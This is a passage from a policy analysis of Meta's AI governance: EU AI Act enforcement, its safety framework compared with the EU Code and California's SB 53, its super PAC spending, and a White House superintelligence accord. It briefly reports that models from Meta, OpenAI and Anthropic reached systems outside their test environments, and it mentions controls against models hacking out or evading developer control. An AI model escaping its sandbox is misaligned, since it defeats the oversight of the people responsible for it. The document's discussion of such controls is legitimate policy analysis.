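The more important change for Meta was an expansion of the AI Office's powers, which took effect on July 27, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone now supervises AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms. Meta's Muse agent falls in the first category, and the AI in its social networks falls in the second.

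When supervising these products, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to a system. A company that resists an investigation or ignores an order can face penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company can also offer commitments to settle a case, and the AI Office can make them legally binding. Meta could not drop binding commitments the way it dropped its stated intention to keep releasing models openly.

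Publishing a model's weights would do little to reduce Meta's obligations in Europe. A company that releases a model under a genuinely free and open license is exempt from some of Article 53's documentation duties, but the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) explained in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. A month later, Constantin (2026) suggested in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that, because of the exemption, Meta's obligations for Muse Wonder would depend on its choice about weights. The exemption might help with a small model such as Muse Glimmer, but almost certainly not with Muse Wonder, which Meta wants to keep proprietary anyway, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

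### Muse arrives in Europe

Meta began offering the Muse agent in the EU on December 7, 2026, according to Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026). Adults can use it on the web and on phones, and it runs on Muse Spark, though Meta didn't say which version, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026). The version matters because the original Muse Spark did far worse than version 1.1 on Meta's test of harmful actions.

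The launch came about three months after Muse's debut. European AI rules, privacy law or the search for local partners may have contributed to the gap. Meta decided the European market was worth entering under a law it had criticized, four months after the Commission gained the power to enforce it.

As of early December 2026, no AI Office case against Meta over its general-purpose models appears to be public. This is weak evidence that Meta complies, because the powers are new and officials can request documents without announcing it. Europe's rules do better on the four questions than anything Meta wrote for itself, because outsiders set them, judge compliance and can impose fines, and Meta can't repeal them. But it is still unclear how strictly the Commission will enforce them against Meta.

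### The Code's wording in Meta's framework

Nine months after the Code came out, Meta published its 2026 framework. Section 5.1, on when Meta will update the document, closely resembles the Code's rules on the same subject:

| | The Code (Measures 1.3 and 1.4) | Meta's framework (section 5.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined" | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that either "has been materially undermined" |
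| Longest interval | 12 months from putting the model on the market, "whichever is sooner" | Twelve months, "whichever is sooner" |
| Review of adequacy | How the company develops, releases and uses models now, and will over the next 12 months | The same |
| Review of adherence | Any breaches, the reasons for them, and plans to prevent more | Adherence, with no further detail |
| Record | Change log saying how and why the text changed | Change log with a justification |
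| Who gets the new version | The AI Office, unredacted, within five business days | The public, with no deadline |

The similarity to the Code is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The trigger, the interval and the 12-month outlook all match, often word for word. Meta also mentions a "Framework assessment", a term that the Code explains at length but section 5.1 never defines.

The words may have reached Meta indirectly. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published a sample safety framework that draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter, and put it in the public domain. Meta had another reason to write a more detailed framework, since California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. But even if Meta's staff worked from METR's sample, the language probably started with the Code. The Code's drafters hoped the safety chapter could be a starting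 point for global standards, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and Meta's use of this language is some evidence that they were right.

It also weakens Kaplan's second objection, at least for this provision. Meta can hardly call a yearly review of adequacy and adherence an intolerable burden after promising one. Borrowing the language also makes commercial sense, because Meta has to show the AI Office somehow that it manages systemic risk, and using wording that officials already accept is an easy way to start.

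The match doesn't show that Meta follows the rest of the Code, or even that it carries out these reviews as the Code's drafters intended. Meta promises to act after something has gone wrong, but not when it foresees a problem. Section 5.1 also doesn't commit it to listing its own breaches or sending the AI Office an unredacted copy. A signatory could withdraw from the Code, but it would have to do so openly and would lose the easier treatment that comes with signing. Meta could remove section 5.1 without any such consequence.

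## The California super PAC, state law and the White House accord

Meta had little say over Europe's rules, but in the United States it can spend money to help elect legislators. It set aside $65 million to do so in the 2026 elections. It focused particularly on California because its headquarters are there and the state passed the first American law aimed at the most powerful AI models.

### Sixty-five million dollars

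In August 2025 Meta announced a super PAC called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Meta funds it, and two Meta policy executives, Brian Rice and Greg Maurer, run it. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. An individual can give a candidate for the California Legislature at most $5,900 per election, according to Johnson and Kimelman's *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026).

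A Meta spokesperson said that "Sacramento's regulatory environment could stifle innovation" and that the committee would back candidates of any party who supported AI development, according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*. California legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year. The committee's platform also covers parents' control over their children's technology, which matters to Meta because of Instagram but has little to do with superintelligence.

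Meta followed in September with a national group, the American Technology Excellence Project, which also concentrates on state politics. Meta gave it $45 million and the California committee $20 million. The national group refunded $22 million in July and August 2026, and the California one refunded $3 million, according to New York Times figures in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). That left Meta's net contributions at about $40 million. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and didn't explain them.

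Public anger is a plausible explanation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that other AI super PACs also cut their spending on congressional races as voters turned against data centers and worried about their jobs. If Meta reacted to the same mood, voters restrained its political spending, which the law did not limit.

### Who won

The California committee spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor, according to Anastasakos. A Meta-funded committee also supported Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city councilmember who won a State Assembly seat, as Wolffe (2026) reported in *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election*.

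Meta and Google provided most of the money for a separate group, California Leads, which spent $17 million on legislative races. At least nine Democrats backed by technology companies and other businesses won seats, according to Wolffe's *Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off* (2026). California Leads also supported several Republicans who lost, including Tony Strickland, a sitting state senator.

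These wins are only moderate evidence of influence, because some of the candidates would have won anyway. The Assembly District 67 race is stronger evidence. Ada Briceño, a labor leader, was well ahead of her nearest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, in her own campaign's polling. Outside groups then spent $9.2 million in under two months attacking her and promoting him. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Pulido got through the primary and won the seat. Briceño blames the spending. A losing candidate's polls and explanations deserve some suspicion, but that much money in a single Assembly primary probably mattered.

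The national group's record is harder to establish because it worked in state races, where each state keeps its own records, and passed about $6 million to other political groups, according to filings compiled by ProPublica. Meta's groups backed both Democrats and Republicans, particularly in states considering AI laws or bans on new data centers. AI super PACs nationwide had trouble turning money into victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026).

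Nobody outside Meta can say how much of this spending was about AI safety. The companies and investors who opposed Briceño don't share a single AI agenda. Airbnb, for example, is mainly a home rental business. Meta wants data centers built and has a large stake in rules about children and social media, so catastrophic risk was probably a small part of what it was paying for. But a legislator who owes a seat partly to Meta's money votes on all of these subjects, including AI safety.

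### What SB 53 requires

Meta opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to TechCrunch, it also lobbied against SB 53, the less strict bill that replaced it. After Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a Meta spokesperson called it a positive step toward balanced regulation.

The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Meta's revenue is about 400 times that. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use to train their models, but Meta very probably has at least one model above the computing threshold.

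A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it governs these practices internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

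Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Meta earned that much in operating income about every six minutes in 2025. The European Union's maximum fine is thousands of times larger. A finding that Meta had broken its own safety policy could still hurt the company, for instance if people injured by a model later sued.

### A binding promise that Meta can rewrite

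Since January 2026, California law has prohibited Meta from releasing a model it has judged dangerous without the safeguards its framework requires, which in 2025 would only have broken a promise. This improvement partly makes up for the framework's lack of penalties.

But Meta can first delete the requirement from its framework. If the change is material, SB 53 requires Meta to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, but no official has to approve either. Meta has already replaced its framework once while the law was in force.

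The law also gives companies a reason to make vague commitments. A company that promises to keep risk "within acceptable levels", as Meta does for its most dangerous models, is much harder to catch in a violation than one that promises a particular test score. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. An attorney general could challenge such an explanation in court, but would have to argue over the meaning of text the company itself wrote.

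Meta's 2026 framework matches SB 53 in several places, though it is usually looser about deadlines:

| | SB 53 | Meta's framework (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | At least 10^26 operations, including later training; some models below that also count |
| Review | At least once a year | At least every twelve months |
| Changes | New text and justification within 30 days of a material change | "Timely" update with a justification |
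| Report on a new model | Before or at release | "In a timely manner in connection with the deployment" |
| Risks from internal use | Summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Summary to "relevant authorities" as appropriate |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report "as appropriate" |
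| Updates to whistleblowers | Monthly | "Regular" |

Meta has to meet SB 53's deadlines whatever its framework says, so the differences between the two have limited importance, though they could cause trouble if Meta's staff follow the framework and forget the law. SB 53 requires a summary of the risk assessment by launch day, and Meta's full safety report on Muse Spark is dated about three weeks after the launch. Whether Meta broke the law depends on how much computing power it used to train the model and whether the safety information it published at launch was enough. The attorney general does not appear to have taken any public action against Meta.

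The sections on whistleblowers are especially similar. Both texts protect employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. But SB 53 required large developers to have an anonymous reporting process from January 2026, and in April Meta said its protocol for these reports was still in development. It already had a general whistleblower policy, which may have been enough to meet the requirement.

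SB 53 also protects employees who take complaints to the attorney general or a federal authority, whereas Meta's own process keeps complaints inside the company. But the law covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, while Meta promises to protect anyone who reports a breach in good faith.

### Attempts to override the states

Federal politicians have tried to block state laws like this one. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for legislation to override them.

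A president can't repeal a state law, so the order left SB 53 in force. Congress could still override the law, or a court could strike it down. Chow reported that Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, which probably makes it harder to pass an override that doesn't replace the state laws with anything.

There is a good argument for a single national standard. AI models work the same way in every state, and fifty sets of deadlines would mostly add legal work. State laws on catastrophic risk have not diverged that much so far, because New York's law on the largest models, signed in December 2025, is based heavily on California's. The public would lose little if a federal override applied SB 53's duties nationwide, but an override that simply removed them would make Meta's framework voluntary again, as it was in 2025.

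### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53, Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed too, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of oversight:

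1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

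The hacking provision came after Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all disclosed cases in which their models reached systems outside their test environments.

None of the layers has a stated power to stop a release. The board committee comes closest, because it must ensure problems get fixed and could reasonably insist on fixing them before launch. But a company could also release the model and repair it afterwards. The accord has no penalties or timetable, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Trump called it morally binding and said the companies are "really gonna be policing each other", as quoted in *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (IANS, 2026). The only means of doing so in the accord's text is regular meetings to agree on standards.

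### Zuckerberg's draft

The idea for the accord came from Zuckerberg, as Gold first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026). At a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping, Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and the two discussed what became the accord. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and circulated a draft before the executives had lunch with Trump the following week. Huang gathered support among the guests. Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. All of these sources were anonymous and Meta declined to comment, but the account is fairly solid because two news organizations reported much the same thing.

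The accord Zuckerberg drafted is stricter than Meta's own framework in that it calls for an outside auditor and a board committee, neither of which the framework requires.

The accord was still easy for him to sign because he had already endorsed outside evaluation and a bigger role for Meta's board, and it doesn't include the coordinated slowdown he had rejected two weeks earlier. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

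Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed, as Stan noted. Amodei signed, then said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg called the accord "a start".

Meta's first major test came within weeks, when it released the weights of Muse Spark Open before the full evaluation report. The accord doesn't forbid this, but it reflects poorly on layered review. Meta does not appear to have named an outside auditor or the board committee responsible for the work under the accord.

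### What Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators see

Two other signatories went further that autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

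Meta has also used outside testers, and Apollo's work on Muse Spark produced some of the most useful criticism of that model. But testing a model only shows how it behaves, and many of the open questions about Meta are about the company's own conduct. An evaluator who works inside the company can also find out whether staff followed the safety policy, what they left out of the public report, and whether anyone monitors the models the company uses internally.

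Neither arrangement lets an evaluator block a release, and Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. The companies could also end the evaluators' access, but they would have to do it in public, and the evaluators could report what they had seen up to then, subject to the redactions.

### Uniform rules, or rules that Meta can live with

Meta's defenders can point out that its political spending is normal for the industry. OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC, and Amodei gave $1 million to a rival network, Public First, which wants tighter regulation, according to Sledge. Companies have a legitimate interest in the laws that govern them, and legislators who have never trained a model can write unworkable laws. Meta's acceptance of SB 53 and its stated preference for industry-wide standards are consistent with a company that wants a small number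 of clear rules.

If Meta mostly wanted uniform rules, its refusal to sign the European Union's Code of Practice is hard to explain, because a single code covered the whole bloc. Meta then helped write an American accord that has no regulator to judge compliance. It seems to care at least as much about who controls the rules as about how many there are.

Meta may still have honest reasons for this. Zuckerberg has argued at length that labs already have the incentive to be careful, and someone who believes that would naturally draft a light accord. But so would someone who only wanted to avoid interference. The accord's text allows that governments may eventually turn the four layers into law, and Meta's response to such legislation could help show which motive it has. If Meta supports a bill that requires an outside audit before release and lets a regulator act on the result, it will have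 accepted a check that it can't rewrite.
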